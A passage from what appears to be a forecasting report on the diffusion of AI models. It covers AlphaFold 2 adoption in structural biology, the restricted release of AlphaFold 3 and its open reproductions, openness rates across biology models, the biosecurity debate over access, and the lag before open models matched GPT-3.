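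Scientists had ColabFold before the journal version of its paper appeared in May 2022. *Exploiting Structural Modelling Tools to Explore Host-Translocated Effector Proteins*, from November 2021, recommended ColabFold's notebooks (web pages that run code) to people without large computers. Packaging AlphaFold 2 into an easier tool therefore took at most four months from the release of its code. By comparison, the median biology technique in Jackson and colleagues' study took seven years to reach a commercial product.

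The skill needed to get a prediction also fell quickly. *Cracking AlphaFold2*, a guide for teachers of undergraduate biochemistry, gives typical run times of 30 minutes to an hour in ColabFold, though large proteins can exhaust the free memory. Fortune (2025) reported that by 2025 many graduate students in biology learned to use AlphaFold as a standard tool. AlphaFold 2 therefore reached the university-class milestone in less than five years, compared with a median of 12 years for the older techniques.

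Interpreting a prediction still takes training. Hill and Stein describe a comparison of about 100 predicted structures with experimental ones. Roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold 2 had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. The model also tends to predict a protein's default shape, but a biologist may need the shape the protein takes when a drug binds to it.

Open code also let outsiders extend AlphaFold 2 before DeepMind did. The first release could not predict how several proteins fit together. Mirdita and colleagues found that they could often get such predictions by joining two protein sequences with a short artificial link, and another researcher soon found a second method. DeepMind later released its own version that could make these predictions.

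The database has depended more on continued work by its owners. Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues acknowledge in *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (2025) that it fell several years behind the main catalogue of protein sequences before they updated it. By September 2026, EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* listed over 260 million predictions. DeepMind has broken up the AlphaFold team, but Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* (August 2026) that outside researchers were already continuing the work. A business-as-usual forecast for an open model can therefore assume that existing copies will remain available, but it needs separate assumptions about who will update the database and whether Google will keep lending GPUs.

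### Uptake among structural biologists

The scientists whose work is closest to AlphaFold 2's are structural biologists, who determine protein structures by experiment. They deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that goes back to the 1970s. Journals have required this since the 1990s, so the archive is a nearly complete record of the field's published output.

Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, analysed 245,396 structures in the archive and their 87,656 associated papers. They counted a structure as AI-assisted if its paper cited a key AlphaFold paper. By this measure, AlphaFold 2 contributed to 20.5% of the structures deposited in 2024. The share was 38.7% for cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins with an electron beam, and 20.2% for X-ray crystallography, which infers a structure from how a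 protein crystal scatters X-rays.

These three percentages do not fit together if they share a denominator. In 2024, scientists deposited 19,322 structures, of which 56.3% came from crystallography, 42% from electron microscopy and 1.6% from nuclear magnetic resonance, according to RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management*, a yearly summary from the archive's American partner. Even if none of the magnetic-resonance papers cited AlphaFold, the overall share should be

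0.563 × 20.2% + 0.42 × 38.7% = 27.6%

For the overall share to be 20.5%, electron microscopy would have to supply no more than about 3% of deposits. A likely explanation is that the overall figure covers all deposits, while the figures for each method cover only structures with a published paper. That would account for the gap if about 74% of the 2024 deposits had a paper. The method figures might also describe the latest quarter instead of the whole year. Until someone settles the point, a forecaster should treat the overall share as somewhere between 20% and 28%.

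Citation is also an imperfect sign of use. Some scientists cite AlphaFold 2 only as background, and others use it without citing it, as happened with Feynman diagrams once they became familiar. For crystallography, Hill and Stein could check recorded use. Most crystallographers use molecular replacement, which needs a similar known structure as a starting point. The archive encourages them to report which one they used, and about 90% do. Between AlphaFold 2's release in mid-2021 and early 2024, about 9% of structures had a reported starting point from AlphaFold. This average includes the slow early months, so it is not directly comparable with the 20.2% for 2024.

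The average also combines proteins for which scientists had very different levels of need. Hill and Stein separated proteins for which the archive already held a similar structure from those for which it did not. They set the cutoff at 30% shared amino acid sequence, the usual rule for whether molecular replacement will work. By early 2024, under three years after the release of the code, scientists were starting from an AlphaFold 2 prediction for over 50% of the proteins without a similar structure, but only 10% of the others. These shares cover crystal structures that scientists solved by molecular replacement and for which they reported a starting point.

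This difference helps explain why adoption has a low ceiling in crystallography as a whole. A crystallographer who already has a good starting structure gains little from a predicted one, even if it is free. In 2021, a forecaster could have estimated the ceiling by counting how many new structures in the archive lacked a similar predecessor, instead of waiting for the adoption curve to flatten. This would be harder for electron microscopy, where researchers also fit predicted structures to their data but leave fewer records of doing so.

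Measuring use through deposits could miss scientists who looked up a prediction and never did the experiment. If many had done this, the number of new structures should have fallen, but Hill and Stein found no decline up to early 2024. According to RCSB PDB, depositors added 20,974 structures in 2025, more than in 2024. Structural biologists seem to have used AlphaFold 2 mainly to help with experiments, so the deposits probably capture most of its use in their field.

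### A forecast from 18 months of data

Sun and colleagues also tested whether early data could predict the later course of adoption. They fitted separate logistic curves for crystallography and electron microscopy to the share of structures from papers citing AlphaFold. They used data only up to late 2022, about 18 months after the release. The curves correctly predicted that growth would slow and the shares would level off.

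A ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, but late 2022 was probably no longer early, which would explain this result. In the logistic equation, proportional growth falls to half its initial rate when use reaches half the ceiling, and a slowdown of that size is easy to see in the data. The two invented curves below both start from 1% at release and have nearly the same initial growth rate.

| Months after release | Ceiling 20%, k = 3.0 a year | Ceiling 60%, k = 2.78 a year |
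|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.8% | 3.8% |
| 12 | 10% | 13% |
| 18 | 17% | 31% |
| 36 | 20% | 59% |

Nobody could tell the two curves apart after six months. The difference is obvious by 18 months, but by then the curve with the lower ceiling has already risen more than four-fifths of the way to it. If AlphaFold 2 followed a similar path, the fit shows that a logistic curve can describe the end of a rapid spread once the slowdown has begun. It isn't evidence that the method would have worked in early 2022, when a forecast would have been more useful.

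A forecaster working at the end of 2022 would also have had less information than Sun and colleagues did. Depositors keep most structures confidential until their paper appears, for up to a year. Many structures from late 2022, and the papers that would show whether AlphaFold was cited, were therefore not yet public at the end of that year. Hill and Stein drop the last 12 months of their data for this reason. Sun and colleagues appear to have collected their data near the end of 2025, when the archive held 247,287 entries, so their record of 2022 was essentially complete. A forecaster would have had to wait until about late 2023 for an equally complete record, and by then the levelling off was much closer.

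One success is not enough to show how often the method fails. AlphaFold 2 is an obvious case to study because it spread widely and left good records, and its S-shaped curve was already visible by the time of the test. The late 2022 cut-off also matters, since a fit that ended six months earlier might have given a very different ceiling. The curves for crystallography and electron microscopy are not independent tests, because both follow the same tool in the same field over the same years.

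The fit may look accurate because of the bias that Van den Bulte and Lilien found, in which estimated ceilings fall too close to the latest total. A ceiling like that will look accurate whenever growth stops. To separate skill from bias, a researcher would need to test the fit on many tools, including some that kept growing and some that failed. For each tool, the researcher would fit the curve at several cut-off dates, using only the data available on each date, and compare the results with a simple rule, such as assuming that the share will stay where it is.

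The levelling off may partly reflect changes in citation rather than use. As AlphaFold 2 becomes part of ordinary training, more scientists may use it without citing it, and some now use AlphaFold 3, its successor. Recent structures may also lack citations because the archive releases a structure when its confidential period ends, even if the paper describing it has not yet appeared. Both effects would make the curve flatten sooner than use does. Someone could test this for crystallography by extending Hill and Stein's records of starting structures beyond early 2024.

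### Counting users and counting papers

The most widely quoted measure of AlphaFold 2's reach is the number of people who have used its database, which is much larger than any count of papers. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues reported in *AlphaFold* in November 2025 that over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries had used it. That month, Bertoni and colleagues put the website's total at 4,501,953 users. EMBL, the European laboratory that includes EMBL-EBI, gave a figure of over 3.4 million in March 2026 in *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*, a statement on the news site Science|Business. An undated Google DeepMind page gives both "over 2 million researchers" and "over three million users".

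These figures cannot all be based on the same definition, since a running total does not fall from 4.5 million to 3.4 million in four months. Changing "users" to "researchers" is also unjustified unless someone has checked who the visitors are. Students, teachers and members of the public can open the site, and a website may count one person twice if they visit from two devices. But the total leaves out scientists who only use ColabFold or who see the predictions in other databases.

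The most detailed count of papers comes from *AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a study for the research group Innovation Growth Lab. Google DeepMind gave the group financial or other support for the work, but the group kept control of the method and the report. The researchers traced citations from three core AlphaFold 2 papers. They found 40,808 papers that cite a core paper directly and another 639,458 connected to one through a chain of citations.

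They estimated that 68.1% of directly citing papers, or about 27,800, used AlphaFold 2 as a method. They extrapolated this from roughly a third of the citations, those for which a text-analysis program could read the full paper and classify the citation's purpose. Some 62,500 scientists had worked on those 27,800 papers. The researchers caution that this number does not represent ongoing use, because it includes any scientist who used the model for one paper in 2022 and never again.

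| What is counted | Figure | Main limitation as a measure of routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the database website | 3 to 4.5 million | One visit is enough |
| Papers citing AlphaFold 2 directly | 40,808 | Includes background citations |
| Directly citing papers that use it as a method | About 27,800 | Extrapolated from a partial sample |
| Researchers on those papers | About 62,500 | One paper is enough |
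| Structures from citing papers, 2024 | 20.5% of deposits | Covers one specialty; citation is a proxy |
| Crystal structures starting from a prediction, early 2024 | 10%, or over 50% where no similar structure existed | Covers one task |

Counting indirect citations gives larger totals. Hassabis and colleagues write that more than 200,000 papers "incorporated elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methodology". Ampudia Vicente and Richardson give two totals, about 269,900 in their summary and over 218,000 in a later section. The higher one fits their network of 680,000 papers, while the lower one seems to belong to an earlier, smaller version. All these totals are too broad to measure adoption, because most of the papers counted cite a method from a paper that is itself connected to AlphaFold 2. A paper could be counted for borrowing a technique for growing cells, even if it has nothing to do with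 structure prediction.

Counts of users, papers and routine adopters also give different speeds, because a scientist enters each count at a different time. Suppose a crystallographer opens the database in August 2021 and then uses a prediction in a new project. She counts as a user from the day she opens the database, but her first citing paper might not appear until early 2023. The median structure in Hill and Stein's data took 11 months from the collection of experimental data to deposit and another five months to public release. She might not complete the second and third projects that show routine use until 2024. A curve of users would therefore place her adoption more than two years earlier than a curve of routine adopters.

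The share of each year's structures is a better basis for estimating a ceiling than a running total of users or papers, because the share can level off or decline. A running total never falls, and it keeps rising as long as anyone new arrives, even if most earlier users have stopped. User totals also have no denominator, so three million visitors might be most of the world's biologists who need protein structures, or a small part of a much larger public.

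This partly explains why AlphaFold 2 can seem to be both levelling off and speeding up. Sun and colleagues found that its share of new structures had flattened, while Innovation Growth Lab reports that its reach through direct and indirect citations is still accelerating. Indirect reach grows automatically as citing papers are themselves cited, although it grew less steeply for other prominent work in structural biology. AlphaFold 2 is probably also still spreading outside that field. Sun and colleagues took papers that mention a gene and used a language model to identify those that drew on protein structures. The share that did so had been rising by 0.10 percentage points a year before AlphaFold 2 and rose by 0.46 points a year afterwards, with most of the extra growth in papers that cite AlphaFold. Adoption among specialists who determine structures may have neared its limit within about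 three years of the code's release, while the many biologists who only use structures were still taking it up.

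## AlphaFold 3 and other biology models: restricted release and reproduction

Google DeepMind shared much less of AlphaFold 3 than it had of AlphaFold 2. DeepMind and its drug-discovery spin-off, Isomorphic Labs, published the new model in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. DeepMind opened a website for predictions but released no code. Biologists worked within the website's limits, pressed DeepMind to release more, and built equivalent models. By the end of November, both DeepMind's code and several rival models were available.

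AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up many drugs. Researchers call this co-folding. The program starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step into a plausible structure. This makes it a diffusion model, a term unrelated to the diffusion of technology.

### From a website to code on request

The website suited small jobs. According to GEN's *AlphaFold 3 angst limited accessibility stirs outcry from researchers*, it allowed each user 10 predictions a day at first and 20 later, and it accepted only a fixed list of small molecules. That was enough for a cell biologist interested in one pair of proteins, but someone screening 1,000 pairs would have needed 100 days at the original limit, and a chemist couldn't enter a new drug candidate. DeepMind also barred commercial use.

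Wankowicz, Beltrao and eight colleagues argued in an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, that nobody outside the company could test the paper's claims or build on the model. One of the ten, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and repeatedly asked for the code without getting it. The paper included pseudocode, a written outline of the program's steps, but the signatories expected that turning it into working software would take months. More than 1,000 scientists had signed the letter by the end of May.

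DeepMind had commercial reasons for restricting the release. Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, quoting *Nature*, reports that the company wanted to give researchers access while protecting its business interests, since Isomorphic Labs was using the model to develop drugs. After the protest, executives promised an academic release within six months. Isomorphic Labs dates the release of the code and weights to 11 November 2024, six months and three days after the paper. Researchers had to apply for the weights, and Tom (2024) told a mailing list on the day of the release that approval took two to three days.

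| | AlphaFold 2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|
| First announced | November 2020 | May 2024 |
| First outside access | July 2021, through code and a database | May 2024, through a website with a daily limit |
| Code released | July 2021 | November 2024 |
| Who can get the weights | Anyone | Academic researchers, on request |
| Commercial use | Permitted | Forbidden |

AlphaFold 3's code came out six months after the model was announced, slightly sooner than AlphaFold 2's, which took eight. The two releases differed mainly in their terms of use. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* lists the permitted users as non-commercial bodies such as universities, research institutes, news organizations and government agencies. Those terms were still in force two years later. The public data for *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), a study of whether AlphaFold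 3 gives the same answers on different hardware, leave out the weights, and even the tables of AlphaFold 3 results carry DeepMind's non-commercial terms. Most drug companies could therefore get the model's abilities only from a reproduction.

### Who reproduced it, and how well

Callaway (2024) reported in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* that by early June 2024 researchers were already aiming to build fully accessible versions of AlphaFold 3. The table lists the main results. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences both permit commercial use.

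| Model | Maker | Release | Months after AlphaFold 3 | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3 | Baidu | August 2024 | 4 | Non-commercial |
| Chai-1 | Chai Discovery | September 2024 | 4 | Restricted at first, later Apache 2.0 |
| Boltz-1 | MIT | November 2024 | 6 | MIT |
| Protenix | ByteDance | January 2025 (report) | 8 | Apache 2.0 in the current version |
| OpenFold3 preview | OpenFold Consortium | October 2025 | 18 | Apache 2.0 |
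| Protenix-v1 | ByteDance | February 2026 | 21 | Open source |
| ESMFold2 | Biohub | May 2026 | 25 | Open, free to use |
| OpenDDE | Aureka | July 2026 | 26 | Apache 2.0 |

The early models did well with small molecules. Baidu reported accuracy comparable to AlphaFold 3's. Chai-1 succeeded on 77% of the cases in PoseBusters, a test of predicting how small molecules bind to proteins. Weights & Biases' *Open Source Chai-1 Outperforms AlphaFold 3* describes this result as slightly better than AlphaFold 3's. *Protenix* also reports state-of-the-art results for proteins bound to small molecules, other proteins and nucleic acids.

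The case for Boltz-1 rested partly on an indirect comparison with AlphaFold 3. MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1* reports that the model predicted an acceptable fit between proteins in 83% of cases from a 2022 contest, compared with 76% for Chai-1. The clinic concluded that Boltz-1 matched Chai-1 "and, therefore, AlphaFold3", which follows only for tasks on which Chai-1 matches AlphaFold 3.

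Antibodies were the exception. These immune proteins, which drug companies use as medicines, bind their targets with flexible loops that are hard to predict. In *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine*, Hua, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested open models on 164 newly published antibody complexes. Boltz-1 got 25% of the interfaces right, Chai-1 about 17%, Protenix-v1 50%, and the team's own OpenDDE 66%. EMBL-EBI notes in a training course that even Boltz-2, the 2025 successor to Boltz-1, was behind AlphaFold 3 on antibodies.

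Open models have now overtaken AlphaFold 3. The Protenix project describes Protenix-v1 as the first fully open model to beat it with the same training-data cut-off date, model size and computing budget per prediction. Tamarind Bio, a company that runs such models for customers, then tested three newer ones on antibodies. In *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3*, the company compares its results with AlphaFold 3's published scores.

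| Model | Success on FoldBench | Success on a harder set of recent structures |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 (published scores) | 47.9% | 60.9% |
| Protenix-v2 | 67.1% | 58.2% |
| ESMFold2 | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| OpenDDE | 76.1% | 64.5% |

The leads are much smaller on the harder set, where Protenix-v2 falls short of AlphaFold 3. Tamarind also says many earlier models did worse in independent tests than their makers had reported, so a developer's own claim of parity is weak evidence of when a model was reproduced.

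Anyone can now switch between these models with little effort. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* offers weights for seven of them, each from a different group, that run in the code DeepMind released for AlphaFold 3. All seven licences allow commercial use. AlphaFold 3's own weights are not included because people must still request them directly from DeepMind.

### Measuring the reproduction lag

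The lag depends on what counts as "about equal ability" and on who needs the model. For small molecules, academics could run a close equivalent after about four months, and companies had one they could freely use and modify after six months. For antibodies, the wait was about two years, until Protenix-v1 and ESMFold2. Six months is a fair summary for AlphaFold 3's main advance, predicting proteins together with other molecules, but it is far too short for a team developing antibody drugs.

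MIT News' *MIT researchers introduce Boltz-1, a fully open-source model for predicting biomolecular structures* reports that Boltz-1 took four months to develop, so about two of the six months passed before the team began. Boltz-1 came out within days of DeepMind's academic release, so it hardly shortened the wait for university scientists, but it gave drug companies access that DeepMind had denied them.

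OpenFold3 took three times as long as Boltz-1, partly because its goal was harder. The OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview* (2025) describes that goal as a bitwise reproduction, which matches the original down to the individual computation. The Boltz-1 team instead made any changes that improved its results. Woody Sherman, who chairs OpenFold's executive committee, explains in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that many small settings in AlphaFold 3 appear in neither the code nor the published supplement. The preview still listed full parity with AlphaFold 3 as unfinished. When the OpenFold Consortium released an update and its training data in March 2026, it reported competitive accuracy on most tasks but said antibodies needed more work.

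OpenFold3 also fell behind schedule. In November 2024, BiopharmaTrend's *AlphaFold3 Goes Open Source* expected it by the end of that year, but the preview arrived ten months after that. A forecast that some team would reproduce AlphaFold 3 by the end of 2024 would have been right, but one that relied on the OpenFold3 team would have been wrong.

The number of teams matters because only the fastest one sets the lag. Suppose each team has an even chance of producing an equivalent within a year. With one team, the chance of a reproduction in that year is 50%. With five independent teams, it is

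1 − 0.5⁵ = 97%

Real teams read the same papers and get stuck on the same problems, so the true chance is lower than 97%. But a model that five groups want to copy is still likely to have a much shorter lag than one that interests a single group, even if all the groups work at the same speed.

### Why the lag was short

DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code but described its design in detail, and other teams worked from that description. Isomorphic Labs (2026) gave rivals far less to work with when it announced IsoDDE, a private drug-design system, on 10 February. On the hardest small-molecule cases, IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, and it produced 2.3 times as many high-accuracy antibody predictions. Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that the accompanying 27-page document revealed little about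 how to achieve these results. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who leads the work on OpenFold3, said "we know nothing of the details".

OpenDDE reached a similar level on antibodies about five months later. Hua and colleagues did it without IsoDDE's recipe, largely by enlarging a known design. They tripled the width of one central part of the network, which raised the computation in that part about ninefold, and relied on code that the AlphaFold, Protenix and OpenFold teams had already published. But they found little connection between accuracy on antibodies and on small molecules, and they do not claim to match IsoDDE on drug binding. On 10 November 2026, nine months after IsoDDE, the start-up SimpleX opened Tetra-1 for trial use. It scored above IsoDDE on public tests of unfamiliar structures and complex interfaces, according to 机器之心's *语言模型推理折叠蛋白质？* (2026).

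Secrecy about the method may therefore add very little delay when the new model improves on a published design, but it could add a year or more if the advance depends on an idea that outsiders have to rediscover. Outsiders may yet reproduce IsoDDE's other abilities, so the five-month figure is right-truncated, like the figures for the laboratory techniques, and includes only the quick successes.

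Most of the experimental structures used to train AlphaFold 3 are in the public Protein Data Bank, so teams reproducing the model did not have to repeat the experiments. Preparing the data still took skill, and the Boltz-1 team named it as one of its biggest challenges.

Private data would be harder to replace. Only about 2% of public protein structures include a druglike molecule, according to Robin Röhm of the software company Apheris, while drug companies hold thousands more. Five of these companies have joined a scheme to train OpenFold3 on roughly 20,000 such structures without showing them to one another. An outsider would need years to recreate the collection. It would cost $2 billion at Hill and Stein's figure of $100,000 per experimental structure, but less in practice because it is cheaper to solve a known protein again with a different drug attached. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed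 Boltz-2, doubts that private data were essential to IsoDDE's results, because his team was still making large gains with public data.

Computing costs have been modest. Teran reports in *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* that Boltz-1 needed only a quarter of AlphaFold 3's training compute. Hua and colleagues trained OpenDDE, a larger model, in about 414,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $830,000, not counting salaries, data preparation or failed attempts. A large grant or a small company could cover it. If training cost ten times what outside teams could pay, and costs halved every year, those teams would be delayed by about 3.3 years.

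OpenFold3 cost much more, about $17 million. Much of the expense seems to have come from preparing data. SandboxAQ, a company that contributed to the project, counts 40 million CPU-hours for generating data and 5 million GPU-hours on top of the training itself. At the same $2 an hour, those GPU-hours alone would cost $10 million. Later teams can reuse the artificial training structures that OpenFold released, as Hua and colleagues did for OpenDDE, so the next fully open version could cost less than the first.

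DeepMind's ban on commercial use created a market for substitutes. MIT News describes a global race to build a version that companies could use, and the biotechnology company Genesis Therapeutics supplied computing and engineering help for Boltz-1. A restricted model of bird migration or soil chemistry would probably attract fewer teams, and possibly none. If only one or two teams tried to reproduce it, a lag of 18 months, like OpenFold3's, would be a more sensible starting estimate than six months.

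These conditions affect one another. Strong demand can attract funding for more computing, and a clear description of the method reduces the number of failed training runs. But demand does little to help reproduction when only the original developer has the necessary data. A forecaster should check access to training data before applying the six-month lag to a new biology model.

### How often developers release biology models

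The research group Epoch AI used a database of 1,196 biology models released since September 2024 to estimate how often developers publish the weights and other parts of their models. To build the database, it started with about 34,000 papers, used language models to find those that described a new model, and had another language model extract the details. Researchers checked 72 of the most notable entries by hand.

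| What developers released | Share of models | What it lets an outsider do |
|---|---|---|
| Code for running the model | 58% | Run it, but only with the weights |
| Training data | 46% | Check what the model learned from, or train another |
| Training code | 28% | Train the model again, given the data and computers |
| Weights | 23% | Run or adapt the trained model, given suitable code |

The most common form of openness, public code for running a model without public weights, is also the least useful on its own. At least 35% of the models are released this way, and an outsider who downloads the code does not get the trained model. Since November 2024, companies have similarly been able to read AlphaFold 3's code but not get its weights. Training code can also be missing when everything else is public. *HelixFold* (2022) had to write its own training program for AlphaFold 2 because DeepMind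 had released code only for making predictions.

Outsiders can get a working model by downloading its weights or by retraining it from public code and data. Weights can be downloaded for 23% of the models. Training code is public for 28%, but some of those models lack public data, so the share that can be retrained could be far lower. Outsiders can therefore run or rebuild between 23% and 51% of the models. The range is wide because Epoch AI's published totals do not show how much the categories overlap.

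A company's private model has no paper and never enters the database, so the shares overstate openness among all models. But they could also understate it, because a program that reads papers can miss weights that developers released after the paper, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold 3.

A smaller survey suggests that leading tools are more open. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 1,131 biological AI tools and examined 57 of the most advanced for potential misuse. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* puts 13 of the 57 in the highest category of concern. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that over 60% of those 13, or about eight, are open source. With so few tools, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 36% to 82%, even if they are treated as a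 random sample.

Epoch AI's 23% covers every model that researchers describe in a paper, including many with few users, while RAND's figure covers a handful of advanced tools chosen for their risk. RAND's "open source" category may also include tools with public code but no weights. 23% is the better starting estimate for a new model that a forecaster knows nothing about. An estimate nearer 60% is plausible for a prominent academic tool, but the developer's own record is more informative than either figure.

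RFdiffusion, which generates new protein shapes, has such a record. The Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington described it in a preprint in December 2022 and released the code and weights in March 2023, before the journal version appeared that July. The newest model in the family, RFD4-Proteina, came out on 21 October 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use, and UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (2026) says it was available immediately. A forecaster extrapolating from this record would expect the institute to release its next model openly within a few months at most.

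The Arc Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, opened its DNA model Evo 2 even faster, releasing the weights, code and training data with the first preprint in February 2025. As a precaution, it had removed certain viral and other pathogen-related sequences from the training data. Evo 2 shows that a large model can be open, since it has 40 billion parameters and is one of the largest biology models in Epoch AI's database.

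DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, by contrast, have become less open. They released AlphaFold 2 openly, restricted AlphaFold 3 and kept IsoDDE private. If business as usual means that this trend continues, their next system will probably stay private too. Practitioners would then have to rely on models from other developers, such as Biohub, ByteDance and the Institute for Protein Design.

### The dispute over restricted access

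People who favour restrictions usually argue from biosecurity, the prevention of deliberate or accidental biological harm. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* argues that some specialized tools could pose greater risks than chatbots. Many groups in many countries can afford to build them, so voluntary restraint by a few companies would achieve little. Developers also have strong traditions of open science, and they can't maintain safeguards on copies that other people hold. Halstead therefore recommends that governments regularly review the published literature and regulate if the findings warrant it. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND said that open biological tools and data worried her more than those of drug companies, which already restrict access.

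The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the security organization that published Teran's survey, proposes managed access as a compromise. Developers would rate each tool's risk, set different levels of access and check that applicants have a legitimate purpose. Most scientists could still use a sensitive tool, but they would have to apply. AlphaFold 3's two-to-three-day approval shows that these checks need not delay academics for long. But DeepMind sorted applicants by whether their work was commercial, and a security system would have to sort them by risk.

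Supporters of openness argue that it helps other scientists make progress. Wankowicz and colleagues point to the tools that outsiders built on AlphaFold 2's open code, including some for protein design. AlQuraishi told GEN that outsiders also learned when AlphaFold 2 fails by studying the model directly, which a website does not allow. Biohub (2026), the research organization co-founded by Priscilla Chan, released ESMFold2 openly, arguing that free tools let researchers everywhere move faster towards cures.

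Both sides cite expert opinion on how dangerous the tools are. Hooker and colleagues reviewed the research, judged much of it speculative or methodologically weak, and concluded that current biological tools pose no immediate risk. Guerra also says that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds, but she expects fast progress and wants protections in place before it does. They disagree less about present tools than about how much evidence is needed to justify restricting access.

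AlphaFold 3 is weak evidence for either side on security. *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, said biosecurity was one factor in the journal's decisions about releasing code. But John Jumper, one of the paper's senior authors, said that DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs had consulted more than 50 experts and found the benefits far greater than the small added risk. The remaining restrictions are on commercial use and protect business interests.

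If rivals can match a restricted model in six months, one developer's caution delays others only briefly and makes a good deal of extra work for scientists. Supporters of restrictions can reply that this is a reason for common rules, because no single developer can hold back an ability that others are free to publish. They can also point out that reproduction in six months depended on a published method and public data. A developer who withheld the method, or trained on data that nobody else had, could expect a longer delay.

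Security restrictions are still rare. Epoch AI found documented safeguards of any kind, including limits on access, in only 3.2% of its 1,196 models, and over half of the models with safeguards were large general-purpose language models. Such precautions cannot explain why 77% of the models lack public weights. Commercial interest is part of the reason, and many academic authors may never have uploaded the files. A business-as-usual forecast should therefore assume that security restrictions will stay rare, and it should list a general licensing rule for biology models as an event that would invalidate the baseline.

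## GPT-3 and the delay before open models catch up

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a large language model, in May 2020 and offered it only as a hosted service. Researchers who wanted to run or modify an equally good model themselves had to wait 23 months, until Meta released OPT-175B. That is almost four times the six-month lag for AlphaFold 3's main advance. Most recent estimates now put open language models three to ten months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights.

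### Nine models from 2020 to 2022

Ben Cottier traced the spread of GPT-3 and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a series of posts based mainly on research from April to August 2022. Seven of the nine were "GPT-3-like", meaning they used the whole network for every token and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³. The other two models were weaker.

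The length of the lag depends on who needs to have the model.

| Event | Date | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind has a better model, Gopher, but keeps it private | December 2020 | 7 |
| Meta offers OPT-175B to researchers who apply | May 2022 | 23 |
| Anyone can download a clearly better model | Not by mid-November 2022 | More than 29 |

Even the 23-month figure involves some judgement. Cottier counted a model as "equally good" if it was at most 2% less accurate than GPT-3, and OPT-175B was about 2% less accurate on average across 14 benchmarks. The limit was somewhat arbitrary, and Cottier chose it partly because Meta had described the two models as comparable. A slightly stricter limit would have excluded OPT-175B and lengthened the lag.

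Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months after it could have been ready, and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. On that estimate, OPT-175B came about 27 months after OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper.

Cottier distinguishes four routes by which a model, or the knowledge of how to build one, reaches a new group.

| Route | What happens | Example |
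|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The owner releases the model, code or data | Meta shares OPT-175B's weights |
| Replication | Another team trains the same design from scratch and comes within 2% of its scores | Meta trains OPT-175B to match GPT-3 |
| Incremental research | A team makes a small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better model | DeepMind builds Gopher |
| Multiple discovery | Two groups arrive at the same result independently | No clear case |

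Before OPT-175B, GPT-3-like models spread mainly through incremental research. This produced nine models, but their owners made none of the weights widely available. Several companies could therefore build such a model before most scientists could download one. Multiple discovery mattered little because the GPT-3 paper came out before its rivals. Cottier guesses that without the paper and related research, another group would have taken six months to make the same discovery, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. The study leaves out leaks and theft, which seemed to have played no part.

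### The diffusion cascade and the main barriers

A closed model can become easier to copy even if its owner releases nothing more. Other groups publish datasets, smaller models, training software and descriptions of their methods, and each release leaves the next team with less to work out or build itself. Cottier calls this a diffusion cascade. For example, the chip company NVIDIA published Megatron-LM, software for training a language model across many processors. Meta used it for OPT-175B, and the research collaboration BigScience used it for its open model BLOOM.

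EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but got only as far as GPT-NeoX-20B, which has about a ninth as many parameters. Cottier estimates that copying GPT-3's published training settings saved the collective about a month. The lack of open training code delayed it by about two months, and the lack of suitable data and data-processing code delayed it by another four weeks. The missing code delayed Meta, which had more staff and money, by only about two weeks.

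These are one researcher's estimates, with wide ranges, but none of them comes close to 23 months. Cottier concluded that the main barrier was access to computing power, followed by expertise in training large models. Data and ideas were much smaller obstacles. In an average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw training data. The comparison with salaries leaves out the cost of finding and hiring people, so it understates how scarce they were.

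Google and DeepMind already had the computers and engineers, but Cottier thinks they were not convinced that very large language models would be so useful. DeepMind was already moving towards such models and passed GPT-3 in seven months, while Google took about 18.

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the most important factor that sped up its reproduction, followed by donated computing and then open-source training tools. Interest in GPT-3 rose most sharply after people began posting examples from OpenAI's hosted service, so a hosted release can speed up reproduction even if the owner doesn't release the weights. Donated computing helped groups that could not have paid for it. The cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI free computing, and French research agencies gave BigScience time on a national supercomputer.

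### What a copy of GPT-3 cost

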